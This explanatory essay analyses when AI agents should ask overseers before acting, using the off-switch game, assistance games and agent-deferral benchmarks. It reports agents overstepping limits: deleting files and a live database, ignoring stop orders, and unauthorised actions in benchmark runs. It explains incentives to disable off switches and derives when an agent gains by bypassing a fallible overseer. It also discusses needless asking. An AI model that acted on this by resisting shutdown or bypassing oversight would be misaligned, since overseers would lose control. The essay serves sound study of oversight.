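# When AI agents should ask a human and when they should act alone

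## When should an AI agent ask before it acts?

An AI agent is an AI system that chooses and carries out actions towards a goal. Unlike a chatbot, which only answers questions, an agent with access to somebody's mailbox, files or bank account can send the message, delete the file or make the payment itself. Many agents consist of a language model connected to software tools, and people instruct them in ordinary language, such as "clear out my inbox", "fix this bug" or "refund the customers who got the wrong order". Such instructions leave much unsaid, so at almost every step the agent can either act, which means carrying out the step it has in mind, or ask, which means submitting the step to a person who may approve, change or stop it. That person, often the user, is called the overseer, and an agent that leaves the decision to the overseer is said to defer.

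### Two kinds of error

An agent can err by asking a needless question or by doing harm that a person would have stopped. William Baude, a law professor at the University of Chicago, asked Anthropic's Claude to renumber pages. The agent deleted his current syllabus and a year of lecture notes in constitutional law, according to Tom's Hardware's *Rogue AI tasked with renumbering pages accidentally deletes law professor's entire syllabus* (November 2026). Dropbox still had copies. One question before the deletion would have taken a few seconds. But if the agent had asked before opening the document and before changing each page number, Baude would have finished sooner by hand.

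Developers worry about both errors. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which sets out how the company's models should behave, criticizes checking in "more than necessary for simple agentic tasks". It also warns against actions that could cause severe or irreversible harm.

*DelegationBench* (Pochampally, 2026) measured the two errors separately. Ten models read 156 short scenarios, each with an instruction, some context and one proposed action, and chose whether to act, ask permission, ask for a missing fact or refuse. Three computer-science students labelled the same scenarios. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol chose to act in 54.8% of the cases where most of the students would have held back, and held back in 19.4% of the cases where most would have acted. For Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, the figures were 20.2% and 29.0%. A single accuracy score would hide this difference between the models.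 The exact percentages deserve less weight, because the students split two to one on nearly half of the scenarios that had a majority label.

Questions also differ in purpose. An agent might ask for a fact, as in "Which of the two files called final_report.pdf do you mean?", or for permission, as in "May I permanently delete this file?" Asking for permission can be right even when the agent knows every relevant fact about the file. This section is mainly about permission, although agents often ask for both in the same message.

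### Policies, payoffs and games

A few terms from decision theory let us define the right amount of asking. A policy is a rule that determines what an agent does in every situation it may face. "Ask before any payment over £100, otherwise act" is a policy, and so is "always ask". The rule doesn't have to be written down. A language model's policy is whatever its training and instructions lead it to do.

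Utility is a number that measures how good an outcome is for someone. If a mailbox owner would rather lose fifty newsletters than one signed contract, then losing the contract has lower utility than losing the newsletters. Expected value is the average utility of the possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities.

Take an agent that handles refunds for a shop. It has drawn up a list of customers and proposes to pay them all in one batch. If the list is right, paying is worth +10 to the shop. If the list is wrong, paying is worth −20, because money sent to the wrong people is hard to get back. The agent puts the probability that the list is right at 0.7. Acting at once then has an expected value of

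0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 20 = 7 − 6 = 1,

and doing nothing is worth 0. With only those two options the agent should pay, though the margin is thin: if the probability fell below two thirds, doing nothing would be better. No single batch ever yields 1, of course. It yields 10 or it loses 20, and a manager who knows these customers might see at a glance which it will be. The figure of 1 takes no account of that manager.

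Once the manager is involved, the result depends on the choices of both the manager and the agent. Game theorists call any such situation a game, even when both parties want the same thing. Asking achieves nothing if the manager approves the list without reading it, and whether the list is worth reading depends on what the agent submits.

A Nash equilibrium is a set of policies, one for each party, from which no party can gain by changing its own policy alone. *The Oversight Game* (Overman and Bayati, 2025) studies a game in which the overseer can correct an action only if the agent asks and the overseer chooses to look. If asking and looking each take a little effort, an agent that never asks and an overseer who never looks are in equilibrium. The agent gains nothing by starting to ask, since the overseer wouldn't read the question, and the overseer gains nothing by starting to look, since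 no question will come. This equilibrium can be bad, because both might be much better off if they changed together.

### Why "always ask" and "never ask" both fail

On Pochampally's scenarios, always asking permission would match the students' majority label 47.7% of the time, and always acting would match it 46.3% of the time. Pochampally chose the mix of scenarios, so these numbers don't measure how often an agent should ask in real work, but they do show that either policy does badly when some tasks call for asking and others don't.

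An agent that always asks uses up human attention. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (2026) treats the overseer as a limited resource shared by several agents, so whether one agent should ask depends on what the others need and when the person is free. The person's answers may also get worse as questions accumulate, an effect known as approval fatigue. Overman and Bayati draw on the International AI Safety Report for the idea of a "passive" loss of control, which happens without active subversion. One cause is that the agent's decisions become too many or too complex to oversee reliably. A person who approves four hundred requests a day is formally in charge of every one but can hardly be said to control them.

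Never asking also carries measurable risks. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization*, collected 44 documented cases in which an agent exceeded its instructions and built 286 test tasks from them. Across 6,864 runs with four models, the agents did something the user had not authorised in 19.2%. The rate was nearly the same at low reasoning effort (19.3%) and high reasoning effort (19.1%). It was 14.0% in runs where the agent consulted the user before finishing the task and 21.6% in runs where it did not. Consulting may not have caused this difference, because the agents may have consulted more on tasks that were easier to keep within bounds. The user in these tests was also more dependable than most real overseers, since it was a near-scripted program that replied whenever an agent contacted it and turned down every proposal that went too far.

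Some of the overreach Zhang and colleagues describe does no material damage. In their opening example, a woman asks her agent which emails she could archive or delete, and the agent answers but also deletes a handful of promotions. She loses nothing she wanted. They still count this as a failure, because she had asked for suggestions and had kept the decision for herself. If only the outcome mattered, the deletions would be harmless, perhaps even useful. But if people also value making the decision themselves, acting without asking does some harm even when it turns out well, and an agent has more reason to ask.

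Users sometimes choose to have an agent never ask. Grigorev, a developer whose agent deleted his data, concluded that he had "over-relied on the AI agent" by letting it make and execute changes from end to end (Fortune, 2026). Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, has settings for how often it checks back, and some programmers prefer to let it decide more on its own. An agent that asks about trivial matters gives its user a good reason to turn off all its questions, including the useful ones.

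### What a list of risky actions can and cannot do

One compromise is to list the actions that need a human's approval. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), a handbook for people who build these systems, recommends explicit confirmation before irreversible actions, such as sending emails, deleting files and making purchases. It also recommends that the agent pass a decision to a human if its estimated chance of success falls below a threshold or the cost exceeds a spending limit.

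There is a good case for deciding in advance what counts as high impact. *Designing for Doubt* (2026) argues that a policy should define this and tie it to particular tools, so that the model does not have to guess from the wording of a request. Models are also good at following rules that determine whether to act or ask. When Pochampally gave three models a written policy that determined the right choice, their accuracy, averaged over cases for acting and cases for asking, was between 97.3% and 100%.

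A list cannot distinguish between two actions that fall under the same entry. In one of Pochampally's examples, a user asks an agent to tidy away the generated files among some downloads. If the agent puts a thumbnail image in the Trash, the user has 30 days to recover it, and few people would object. Permanently deleting the thumbnail is a bigger step, though the instruction is the same. Which file is deleted also matters. Permanently deleting a disposable cache file is routine, but permanently deleting thesis_final.docx may be a catastrophe. To show how well surface features alone can predict the students' labels, Pochampally wrote a crude rule that looks for 14 risk words and 15 phrases that signal missing information. It matched the labels on 69.1% of scenarios, a higher rate than eight of the ten models achieved. Yet in 48 pairs of scenarios meant to differ in a single relevant feature,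 such as whether the action was reversible, the rule changed its output in only 9. Pochampally devised the rule after seeing the scenarios, as a deliberate counterexample, so the 69.1% overstates how well it works, and the result on the pairs is more informative.

Users' own categories have the same problem. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) describes an experiment in which participants supervised one agent through a scripted day of 18 actions. The day's goals required 11 of them, and the other 7 went too far. Both groups included actions that spent money, sent information and deleted things. Thirteen of the 18 actions fell into at least one of the study's four risk categories, so a rule that asked about all four would interrupt the user 13 times, at least 6 of them needlessly.

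Sometimes the agent misjudges the context. Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'* describes an agent in the coding tool Cursor that was working in a test copy of software from the company PocketOS. It ran into a problem with its credentials and reportedly decided to fix it by deleting some stored data, which turned out to include PocketOS's live database. In a true test environment, the same command would have been a nuisance at worst. A rule requiring confirmation for every deletion would have made the agent ask first, but it would also have made it ask before deleting any cache file. It is therefore worth listing the few actions that are nearly always dangerous and requiring confirmation for those, while leaving some room for judgement on everything else. In the Model Spec, its guidelines for model behaviour, OpenAI (2025) tells its models to work out which actions are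 sensitive to assumptions about the user's intent and to ask "as appropriate". This is sensible advice, but it doesn't specify when asking is appropriate.

### Asking, obeying and permitting shutdown

People often confuse three things that an agent can do for the person in charge of it: ask before acting, obey an order, and permit shutdown, which means leaving people able to stop it.

An incident from February 2026 illustrates the difference between failing to ask, failing to obey, and resisting being stopped. Summer Yue, who directs alignment and safety research at Meta's superintelligence laboratory, told an agent called OpenClaw to confirm before acting, but it began deleting her inbox without asking. Ahmed (2026), in *The world's largest tech gathering is talking about 'accountability laundering'*, adds that she had first tried the agent on a small "toy" inbox, and that her real inbox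 was too large for the instruction she had used there. The agent also failed to obey. Krebs on Security (2026) describes screenshots in which Yue orders it to stop while the deletions continue. She could not halt it from her phone and ran to the computer. Nothing in Ahmed's account suggests that the agent did anything to keep her from reaching it.

Other combinations are possible. A refund agent might carry out every order exactly and never ask about what the orders don't cover. Another might openly refuse to pay a customer it believes is a fraudster, but still let the manager switch it off. Anthropic wants something close to the second. According to *Being Broadly Safe*, a chapter of its constitution, being open to oversight, which "does not mean blind obedience", means not actively undermining the people who have the authority to check the system, for instance when they tell it to stop.

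This disposition is usually called corrigibility. An agent is corrigible if it accepts correction or shutdown without resisting or evading it. A corrigible agent doesn't need to ask much, but when an action is fast and irreversible, the overseer can only intervene beforehand, so corrigibility helps little unless the agent asks first. The PocketOS deletion took nine seconds, and an agent's willingness to stop on request would not have helped if nobody could have made the request in that time.

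### Why a goal gives an agent a reason to avoid shutdown

An AI agent may not be corrigible by default. Some commentators have concluded that an AI system would have no reason to resist the off switch, since a machine doesn't fear death unless somebody builds that fear in. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) counters with an argument it credits to Steve Omohundro: staying in operation is useful for nearly every goal, so an agent can have a reason to protect itself even if it doesn't care about survival. Stuart Russell, a co-author, summarizes the argument as "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead."

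Suppose a robot's only goal is to deliver a cup of coffee, worth 10 if the coffee arrives and 0 if it does not. There is a one in ten chance that somebody switches the robot off on the way, and otherwise it will succeed. If the robot leaves the switch alone, its expected value is 0.9 × 10 = 9. If it can disable the switch without penalty, its expected value is 10. Disabling the switch would also have the higher expected value if the task were sorting mail, paying refunds or proving theorems, because the calculation does not depend on the task.

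The conclusion is rightly limited to "almost any goal", and it depends on several assumptions. The agent must be able to foresee the shutdown and do something about it, and its goal must not reward stopping when people want it to stop. It must also choose whatever has the highest expected value, an idealisation that a language model with tools may fit only loosely. The argument establishes an incentive, but experiments are needed to determine how strongly a given system responds to it.

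The same reasoning applies to asking. An agent whose utility counts only refunds paid, whether or not they were owed, gains nothing by asking a manager who might say no. It treats a refusal like a power cut, as an obstacle with no bearing on whether the refunds were a good idea. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues built their off-switch game to study what happens without that last assumption. The agent in the game is unsure what people want, so it treats a person's attempt to switch it off as evidence of what they want.

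## Why would an agent let a human stop it?

The coffee robot disables its off switch because the goal is its own and it is certain what the goal is. An agent has a reason to leave the switch alone if it is working towards someone else's goal and is unsure what that goal is. Assistance games describe such agents.

### One payoff, known only to the human

In an assistance game, a human and an AI agent receive the same payoff, but only the human knows what earns it. Fern, Natarajan and colleagues studied an early version in *A Decision-Theoretic Model of Assistance* (2014). A person picks a goal, such as a dish to cook, and an assistant sees all the person's actions but not the goal. The two take turns, and the assistant, which may pass, tries to maximise the total reward as the person would count it. In one test, people clicked through folders on a computer to open or save a file, while the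 assistant guessed the destination and offered shortcuts.

Fern and colleagues modelled the human as a fixed rule that gives the probability of each action for each goal. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) instead makes the human and the robot players in a game, so the human can take the robot's ignorance into account. (Inverse reinforcement learning means working out what someone wants from what they do.) At the start of the game, a parameter θ, which determines how much things are worth, is drawn at random. Only the human sees θ, but both players know how likely each value was. At every step both act, and both receive the reward R(s, a_H, a_R; θ), which depends on the state of the world, the two actions and θ.

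An agent can share a human's payoff without copying the human's desires. A robot that watches somebody make coffee every morning should learn to bring that person coffee, not to want coffee for itself.

Because the human and the robot share a payoff, the human gains by teaching and the robot gains by learning, though neither has that as an explicit goal. In one of the paper's examples, the two make office supplies. A paperclip is worth θ to the human and a staple is worth 1 − θ. The human first makes two items, and then the robot makes either 50 of each or 90 of one kind. Suppose θ is 0.51, and the robot starts out thinking every value between 0 and 1 is equally likely. A human working alone would make two paperclips, worth 1.02, rather than one of each, worth 1. But a robot that assumes the human is working alone learns from two paperclips only that θ is above one half. It estimates θ at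 0.75 and makes 90 paperclips, worth 45.9. If the human instead gives up 0.02 by making one of each, the robot infers that the two are about equally valuable and makes 50 of each, worth 50, which is 4.1 more.

### The off-switch game, move by move

The off-switch game is a very small assistance game. The agent is considering a single action, which is worth U to the overseer. The overseer knows U, but the agent has only a probability distribution over it. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues assume that the overseer can judge this one proposal but cannot write down everything she values. If she could, the agent could just read it.

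The agent moves first. It can act at once without asking the overseer, which yields U whether or not she approves. It can switch itself off, which yields 0. Or it can propose the action and wait for the overseer to either let it go ahead or switch it off.

| The agent's move | Overseer would stop it | Overseer would let it proceed |
|---|---|---|
| Act at once | U | U |
| Propose and wait | 0 | U |
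| Switch itself off | 0 | 0 |

The off switch can stand for any veto. Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues (2017) stress in *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game* that the game models every situation in which an agent may leave a decision to a human. The refund agent plays this game whenever it draws up a list and waits, because that is the same as asking a human to decide.

The deferral incentive, written Δ, is the expected value of waiting minus the value of the better of the other two moves. If π(U) is the probability that the overseer allows an action worth U, then

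Δ = E[π(U) · U] − max(E[U], 0),

where E stands for the expected value according to the agent's beliefs. When Δ is positive, the agent does best to wait. When it is negative, the agent does better without the human.

Suppose the overseer is rational, which in this game means that she allows the action if U is at least 0 and stops it otherwise. This definition is demanding, because she has to know what the action is worth to her and choose accordingly. If the agent waits, it gets max(U, 0), which is U if she allows the action and 0 if she stops it. This is never less than U or 0, so on average waiting is worth at least as much as acting or switching off. Therefore Δ can't be negative.

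The same reasoning gives the size of Δ. Waiting is better than acting by the amount of harm the overseer can be expected to prevent. It is better than switching off by the amount of good she can be expected to let through. Δ is the smaller of these amounts:

Δ = min{ Pr(U < 0) · E[−U | U < 0], Pr(U > 0) · E[U | U > 0] }.

If the agent thinks the action could turn out either good or bad, both amounts are positive, and so is Δ. This holds however lopsided the odds are, so an agent that is 99% sure of its plan still does better to show it to a rational overseer first.

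In the refund example (+10 with probability 0.7, −20 with probability 0.3), paying at once was worth 1. A manager who never errs approves the right lists and blocks the wrong ones, so asking is worth 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 0 = 7. This gives Δ = 7 − 1 = 6, which is the expected loss she prevents (0.3 × 20).

The example applies more widely because, as Wängberg and colleagues showed, the exact shape of the agent's beliefs doesn't matter. With a rational overseer, the agent's decision depends only on the probability that the action is good, its average value if good and its average value if bad.

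### Certainty removes the incentive

If only the agent's confidence in the list changes, the values are as follows.

| Probability that the list is right | Pay at once | Ask a faultless manager | Δ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | −17 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.50 | −5 | 5 | 5 |
| 0.67 (two thirds) | 0 | 6.67 | 6.67 |
| 0.70 | 1 | 7 | 6 |
| 0.90 | 7 | 9 | 2 |
| 0.99 | 9.7 | 9.9 | 0.2 |
| 1.00 | 10 | 10 | 0 |

Δ is largest at two thirds, where the agent would otherwise be indifferent between paying and doing nothing, and it falls to zero as the agent becomes sure either way. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found the same pattern when the agent's belief about U follows a bell curve. Δ grows as the curve widens and shrinks as its centre moves away from zero in either direction.

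An agent with a Δ of exactly 0 has no reason to either resist or consult its overseer. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that if an agent is certain of U, waiting for the overseer's decision is optimal only if she is perfectly rational. Any chance that she will decide wrongly gives such an agent a reason to bypass her.

### Why free information never hurts

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues call their argument "exactly analogous" to an older theorem, which states that free information never lowers the expected value of a decision. In *The Value of Knowledge*, Skyrms credits the classic proof to a 1967 note by I. J. Good. He also found a version of it in two unpublished manuscript pages that Frank Ramsey wrote in the 1920s.

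The proof compares two orders of doing things. Someone who decides now must choose one act and live with it whatever the facts turn out to be. Someone who first hears an answer can choose the best act for each answer separately. Let g(k, j) be the probability of answer k times the expected value of act j given that answer. Then

Σₖ maxⱼ g(k, j) ≥ maxⱼ Σₖ g(k, j).

The left side is the value of deciding after hearing the answer, and the right side is the value of deciding before. They are equal only if the same act is best whatever the answer. For the refund agent, the right side is 1, the value of paying whether or not the manager approves the list, and the left side is 7, the value of paying only if she approves it.

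In the theorem, the person who receives the information also makes the decision, whereas in the off-switch game the overseer decides for the agent. This makes no difference if the overseer is rational, because she decides as the agent would if it knew U. It can matter if the agent has another way to learn U. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that such an agent may have an incentive to disable its switch, gather the information, and then decide.

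Skyrms also states the proof's assumptions. Getting the information must not change the situation. Lighting a match to check that it is dry breaks this condition, because it uses up the match. Asking the manager would break it too if the refunds could only be paid that morning and she answered in the afternoon. The decision-maker must also expect to draw the right conclusion from the answer and then act on it. The theorem fails in some versions of decision theory, such as Richard Jeffrey's, which counts an act as better if it is evidence of good news, even if it does nothing to bring the good news about. Someone who follows that theory may turn down free information. In *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed*, Neth (2025) uses this point against the off-switch game, arguing that AI agents might not value learning, or might not be certain to learn what people actually prefer.

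### A switch pressed at random

The agent loses its incentive to let itself be stopped if the switch is unrelated to whether the action is good. Suppose a faulty circuit replaces the manager and approves 70% of batches at random. It approves as often as she does, but three in ten of the batches it approves are still wrong. Waiting is therefore worth only 0.7 × 1 = 0.7, while paying at once is worth 1. Δ is −0.3, so the agent should bypass the circuit.

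If the probability of approval is a constant q, waiting is worth q · E[U]. This lies between 0 and E[U], so waiting is never worth more than the better of acting and switching off. A manager who approves every list unread has a q of 1, and Δ is 0. The coffee robot's one-in-ten chance of being switched off was also random. It was unrelated to whether anybody still wanted coffee, so the robot could learn nothing from being switched off.

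Uncertainty is only one way to make an agent accept shutdown. Wängberg and colleagues mention proposals to give the agent the same utility whatever the human decides, to keep it from learning that shutdown is possible, or to make it prefer being shut down. An agent built in one of these ways might well be easy to stop, but it would gain nothing from asking, because the human's choice would not help it do its task better.

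The human's choice must carry information, and the agent must interpret it correctly. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (Lazarski and Fisac, 2026) gives an example in which a person and a robot build a shape out of blocks. The person wants shape A, but the robot thinks shape B is more likely. Two blocks are in place. Someone building A alone would have to put the next block at the side, while someone building B alone would be equally likely to put it at the side or on top. If the robot assumes that the person moves as if alone, a block at the side doubles its odds for A, because that move is twice as likely under A as under B. But if the robot initially gave B a probability of more than two thirds, it still thinks B is more likely and completes B. A block on top would only strengthen its belief in B, so the person has no move that gets A built.

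Although this robot is uncertain, shares the person's payoff, and updates its beliefs by the rules of probability, the person still can't correct it. Lazarski and Fisac propose that the robot assume people choose their moves partly to inform it. A person who wanted B could have made that clear by putting a block on top, so the robot now treats a block at the side as evidence for A and switches to A, however strongly it believed in B.

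### How unsure should a designer make the agent?

A designer can make an agent defer more by making it more uncertain, but too much uncertainty makes the agent less useful. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues examined this tradeoff in a modified game, in which a designer builds a robot for a customer she has never met. She knows how preferences vary across customers, and the robot will receive a noisy signal of what this customer wants. If she programs the robot to believe that the signal is noisier than it really is, the robot becomes less certain and Δ rises. But the robot produces the most value when it is exactly as uncertain as the evidence warrants.

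Too much doubt does harm even when an overseer can block bad proposals, because she can judge only what the agent puts in front of her. Suppose an agent has two candidate refund lists, one with a 0.7 probability of being right and the other 0.2, and a faultless manager will look at only one. A correct list is worth 10 and a blocked one nothing. An agent that uses its evidence submits the better list, for an expected value of 7. An agent so doubtful that it ignores the evidence picks at random, for an expected value of (7 + 2) / 2 = 4.5. With ten lists, one at 0.7 and nine at 0.2, the random pick is worth (7 + 9 × 2) / 10 = 2.5. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues likewise found that the loss grows with the number of options, and they concluded that incentives for oversight will probably be harder to create as an AI system's decisions become more complex.

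An overconfident agent asks too rarely. Suppose the true probability that the list is right is 0.7, but the agent puts it at 0.999. It then calculates Δ as 20 × 0.001 = 0.02, so it will skip the question if asking is even slightly inconvenient. The shop then misses an expected gain of 6. In the paper's words, an overconfident agent "will be difficult to correct" and an underconfident one "will be ineffective".

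So the designer should aim for calibration, meaning that the agent is right about 70% of the time when it is 70% sure. *Interactive Task Alignment as a POMDP* (2026) measured how sure language models were of the user's intended task when they stopped asking questions and committed to an answer. Larger models ranked the right task higher, but neither their confidence nor their calibration changed consistently with size. On a set of command-line tasks called Terminal-Bench, the 9-billion-parameter version of Qwen3.5 was confidently wrong in 4.8% of cases, and the 397-billion-parameter version in 17.9%. On the theory above, such cases are the worst kind, because an agent that is sure of the wrong task sees nothing to gain by checking.

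### From ten goals to 10⁴⁰⁰

For years, the main objection to assistance games was that nobody could solve one of realistic size. The agent has to plan while part of the situation, the human's goal, stays hidden, and planning of this kind is notoriously hard. Fern and colleagues proved their version PSPACE-complete, which puts it among problems for which no fast general method is known, even when every action has a predictable effect. Theorists then found some shortcuts. The 2016 paper on cooperative inverse reinforcement learning established that the robot can plan optimally by tracking only the current state and its beliefs about θ. Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues (2018), in *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, used the fact that the human knows everything relevant to cut the computation by an exponential factor. (Without that assumption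 the theory changes in other ways too: Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024), in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, found that an agent with private information sometimes avoids shutdown even by a perfectly rational human.)

Still, most of these games had about ten possible goals or fewer. Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025), in *AssistanceZero*, built one with more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible goals, set in a version of the building game Minecraft. The human sees the plan of a house and the assistant does not. Both get +1 for each correct block placed or removed and −1 for each incorrect one.

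A standard reinforcement-learning method, PPO, failed at this. Most blocks that an ignorant assistant places are wrong, so the assistant learned to build almost nothing. Laidlaw and colleagues also tried rewarding the assistant only for its own blocks. This helped slightly, but they warn that it could be dangerous because the assistant may have an incentive to keep the human from building so that it can place the blocks itself. A shared reward can't create that incentive.

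The paper's method, AssistanceZero, separates guessing the goal from choosing what to do. A neural network predicts the finished house and the human's next actions, and a search procedure like the one in the Go program AlphaZero uses those predictions to plan. Working with a simulated human, the assistant built 26% of the house and cut the human's actions from 245 to 179. An assistant trained to imitate an expert helper built about 3%. Real players rated AssistanceZero's helpfulness at 3.1 out of 5, compared with 1.7 for the imitating assistant and 4.0 for a human expert.

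The players were particularly impressed by how the assistant took corrections. When it had built the walls too high and the human broke one of the extra blocks, it removed the others itself. The theory predicts this behaviour from an agent that treats an objection as evidence about the goal. However, players could only move, place blocks and break them. Nobody could switch the assistant off, so this was not a test of the off-switch game.

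Laidlaw and colleagues sketched how to train language models in the same way, with chat messages as the moves and a hidden task description as the goal. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026) applies assistance games to language models without any training. In its method, REVOIR, a model lists several guesses at what the user means and weights them by how well they fit the conversation. The model then predicts how the user would answer a question under each guess and estimates how much the answer would improve its next action. It asks only if the expected improvement outweighs the trouble of reading and answering the question.

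In a simulated kitchen, where users had unstated preferences such as non-dairy milk, REVOIR satisfied between 56% and 59% of those preferences. A model fine-tuned to ask clarifying questions satisfied 44% and asked about five times as many questions. REVOIR also did about six percentage points better than a policy of always asking. On a second task, answering ambiguous questions, it asked less when the user could correct a bad answer afterwards, which is appropriate because a correction also provides information. Letting a model reason for longer did not have the same effect. At higher reasoning settings, GPT-5.4-mini asked very few clarifying questions, and its answers did not consistently improve.

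REVOIR looks only one question ahead, and the questions in these tests were about what the user wanted rather than whether the agent had permission to do something risky. The tests also used simulated users. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues report that the method still worked fairly well when the simulated user was inattentive, but they have not yet tested it with real people.

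## What happens when the human makes mistakes?

So far we have assumed that the overseer knows what each action is worth to her and chooses accordingly. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give an example where this assumption fails, in which a self-driving car takes a toddler to preschool with no adult on board. In their view, a car that offered its passenger a large red button for switching it off would be behaving irresponsibly. The car has little uncertainty about its goal, which is to drive safely to the school, and the toddler may press the switch because it is red. Even if something were wrong with the driving, a toddler would be unlikely to identify the problem or respond sensibly. The argument depends on the child's limited judgement, and they add that it would not apply to an adult with a physical disability.

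### A human who errs more when less is at stake

Most overseers are neither faultless nor toddlers. To cover the range in between, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues use a noisily rational human, a modelled person who usually chooses the better option and errs more often when the options are close in value. The probability that she lets an action worth U go ahead is

π(U) = 1 / (1 + e^(−U/β)).

The number β measures how error-prone she is. When β is close to 0, she approves almost every action with a positive U and stops almost every action with a negative one. As β grows, her decision approaches a coin toss, whatever the action is worth.

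If the manager in the refund example has a β of 10, she rejects 27% of the right lists, which are worth +10, and approves 12% of the wrong ones, which are worth −20. She errs less on the wrong lists because more is at stake. Asking her is worth 4.4, well below the 7 from a faultless manager but much better than the 1 from paying at once. Asking stops being worthwhile only when β reaches about 95, where she approves 53% of the right lists and 45% of the wrong ones. A manager who is barely better than chance is worth consulting here because the agent is itself close to undecided.

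### The deferral incentive, term by term

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also derived a general formula for Δ, the deferral incentive. It applies when the agent's belief about U follows a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ²:

Δ = σ² · E[π′(U)] − |μ| · Pr(C).

C stands for a correction, which happens when the overseer reverses what the agent would have done without her. If μ is positive, the agent would have acted, so a correction means stopping it. If μ is negative, the agent would have done nothing, so a correction means letting the action go ahead.

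The second term, |μ| · Pr(C), is the loss that corrections would cause if they were unrelated to the value of the action. Lightning striking the agent's power supply would cause this loss, as would the faulty circuit that approved refunds at random.

In the first term, π′ is the slope of the overseer's approval curve, or how much more likely she becomes to approve an action as it gets slightly better. Its average, E[π′], measures how well her choices track the action's value. The formula multiplies this average by σ², the agent's uncertainty about that value, because her knowledge is of little use to an agent that already knows what the action is worth. If she were on average more likely to approve worse actions, the first term would be negative and the agent should never defer to her.

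The proof starts with the value of waiting for her decision, which for any bell curve is E[U · π(U)] = μ · E[π(U)] + σ² · E[π′(U)]. When μ is positive, the alternative is to act, which is worth μ. Subtracting μ leaves σ² · E[π′(U)] − μ · (1 − E[π(U)]), where 1 − E[π(U)] is the probability that she stops the agent.

The table below shows this balance for an action that the agent expects to be worth 5. The overseer estimates the action's value with a random error that also follows a bell curve, and approves if her estimate is positive.

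| Agent's uncertainty (σ) | Spread of the overseer's error | First term | Second term | Δ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0 | 3.52 | 1.54 | 1.98 |
| 10 | 10 | 2.65 | 1.81 | 0.84 |
| 10 | 30 | 1.25 | 2.19 | −0.94 |
| 1 | 10 | 0.04 | 1.55 | −1.51 |

The second and fourth rows have the same overseer, but the agent should ask her when σ is 10 and act alone when σ is 1. With a σ of 1, it has almost nothing to learn from her, and her errors would still block some good actions. The car with the toddler is an extreme version of the fourth row. At the other extreme, if μ is 0, the second term is 0, and the agent should consult anyone who is even slightly more likely to approve an action the better it is.

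### Blocking good actions and missing bad ones

The refund example does not involve a bell curve, but there the effect of errors is easy to calculate directly. Suppose the manager errs at a rate e in both directions, so that she rejects a fraction e of the right lists and approves a fraction e of the wrong ones. Asking her is then worth

0.7 × 10 × (1 − e) − 0.3 × 20 × e = 7 − 13e.

Paying at once is worth 1, so asking is better when e is below 6/13, or about 0.46. This threshold falls quickly as the agent becomes more confident.

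| Probability that the list is right | Asking pays if the manager's error rate is below |
|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.33 |
| 0.67 (two thirds) | 0.50 |
| 0.70 | 0.46 |
| 0.90 | 0.18 |
| 0.99 | 0.02 |

(In the first row the agent's alternative to asking is to do nothing. From two thirds upwards it is to pay.)

Asking can go wrong even when the human makes no mistake. Neth considers an assistant that may book an expensive hotel for a woman called Alice. The assistant thinks the booking is equally likely to be worth any amount from −10 to 90 to her. Booking without asking is worth 40, and asking is worth 40.5 if Alice always answers correctly and the assistant always understands her. Neth points out that a noisy channel might turn her "yes" into a "no" or the reverse. On these numbers, even if Alice knows exactly what she wants, asking is worthwhile only if this happens to fewer than about 1.2% of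 her answers.

A single error rate, however, does not distinguish between rejecting right lists and approving wrong ones, and the difference is important. If a manager approves every right list but misses a fraction m of the wrong ones, asking her is worth 7 − 6m, which is 6(1 − m) more than paying at once. This gain, Δ, is never negative. Even if she misses nine wrong lists in ten, asking her saves the shop 0.6 per batch on average, and if she misses all of them, Δ is 0.

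If she also rejects a fraction f of the right lists, then

Δ = 6(1 − m) − 7f.

Only the last part can make Δ negative. If asking has no downside of its own, the agent therefore has a reason to bypass a manager who refuses too many good proposals, but not one who merely approves bad ones. For an agent that would otherwise do nothing, only mistaken approvals can make asking worse than not asking, because a mistaken refusal leads to the same inaction. A designer who wants to know whether an agent will keep asking therefore needs to measure its overseers' rates of mistaken refusals and mistaken approvals separately.

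Wängberg and colleagues proved that calculations like these work for any pattern of human mistakes. With a rational overseer, the agent needed only three numbers about the action. With a fallible one it needs two more: the probabilities that she decides correctly when the action is good and when it is bad. Acting beats asking exactly when the good she would wrongly block is worth more than the harm she would rightly block, which in the refund example means that 7f is greater than 6(1 − m). (The printed theorem has a slip in its last term, where it uses the probability that she is right about a bad action instead of the probability that she is wrong. The proof has the correct version.)

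Game theory assumes rational players, so Wängberg and colleagues model a fallible human as someone who is always rational but sometimes wants the opposite of what is good for her. This is odd as psychology, but it works in this game because she has only two options, and a mistake always means choosing the other one. With three or more options, someone who slips would behave differently from someone who wants the worst outcome.

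### Orders from someone who makes slips

In the off-switch game, the agent decides whether to let the human have a say. In *Should Robots be Obedient?*, Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017) study a robot that has already heard from the human. In each round, she orders it to take a particular action, and it chooses whether to obey or do something else.

Every action has features, such as how much it costs or how long it takes. The human's payoff is a weighted sum of these features, and only she knows the weights. She is noisily rational, so she is most likely to order the best action but sometimes orders a worse one. The robot shares her payoff and estimates the weights from the orders she has given.

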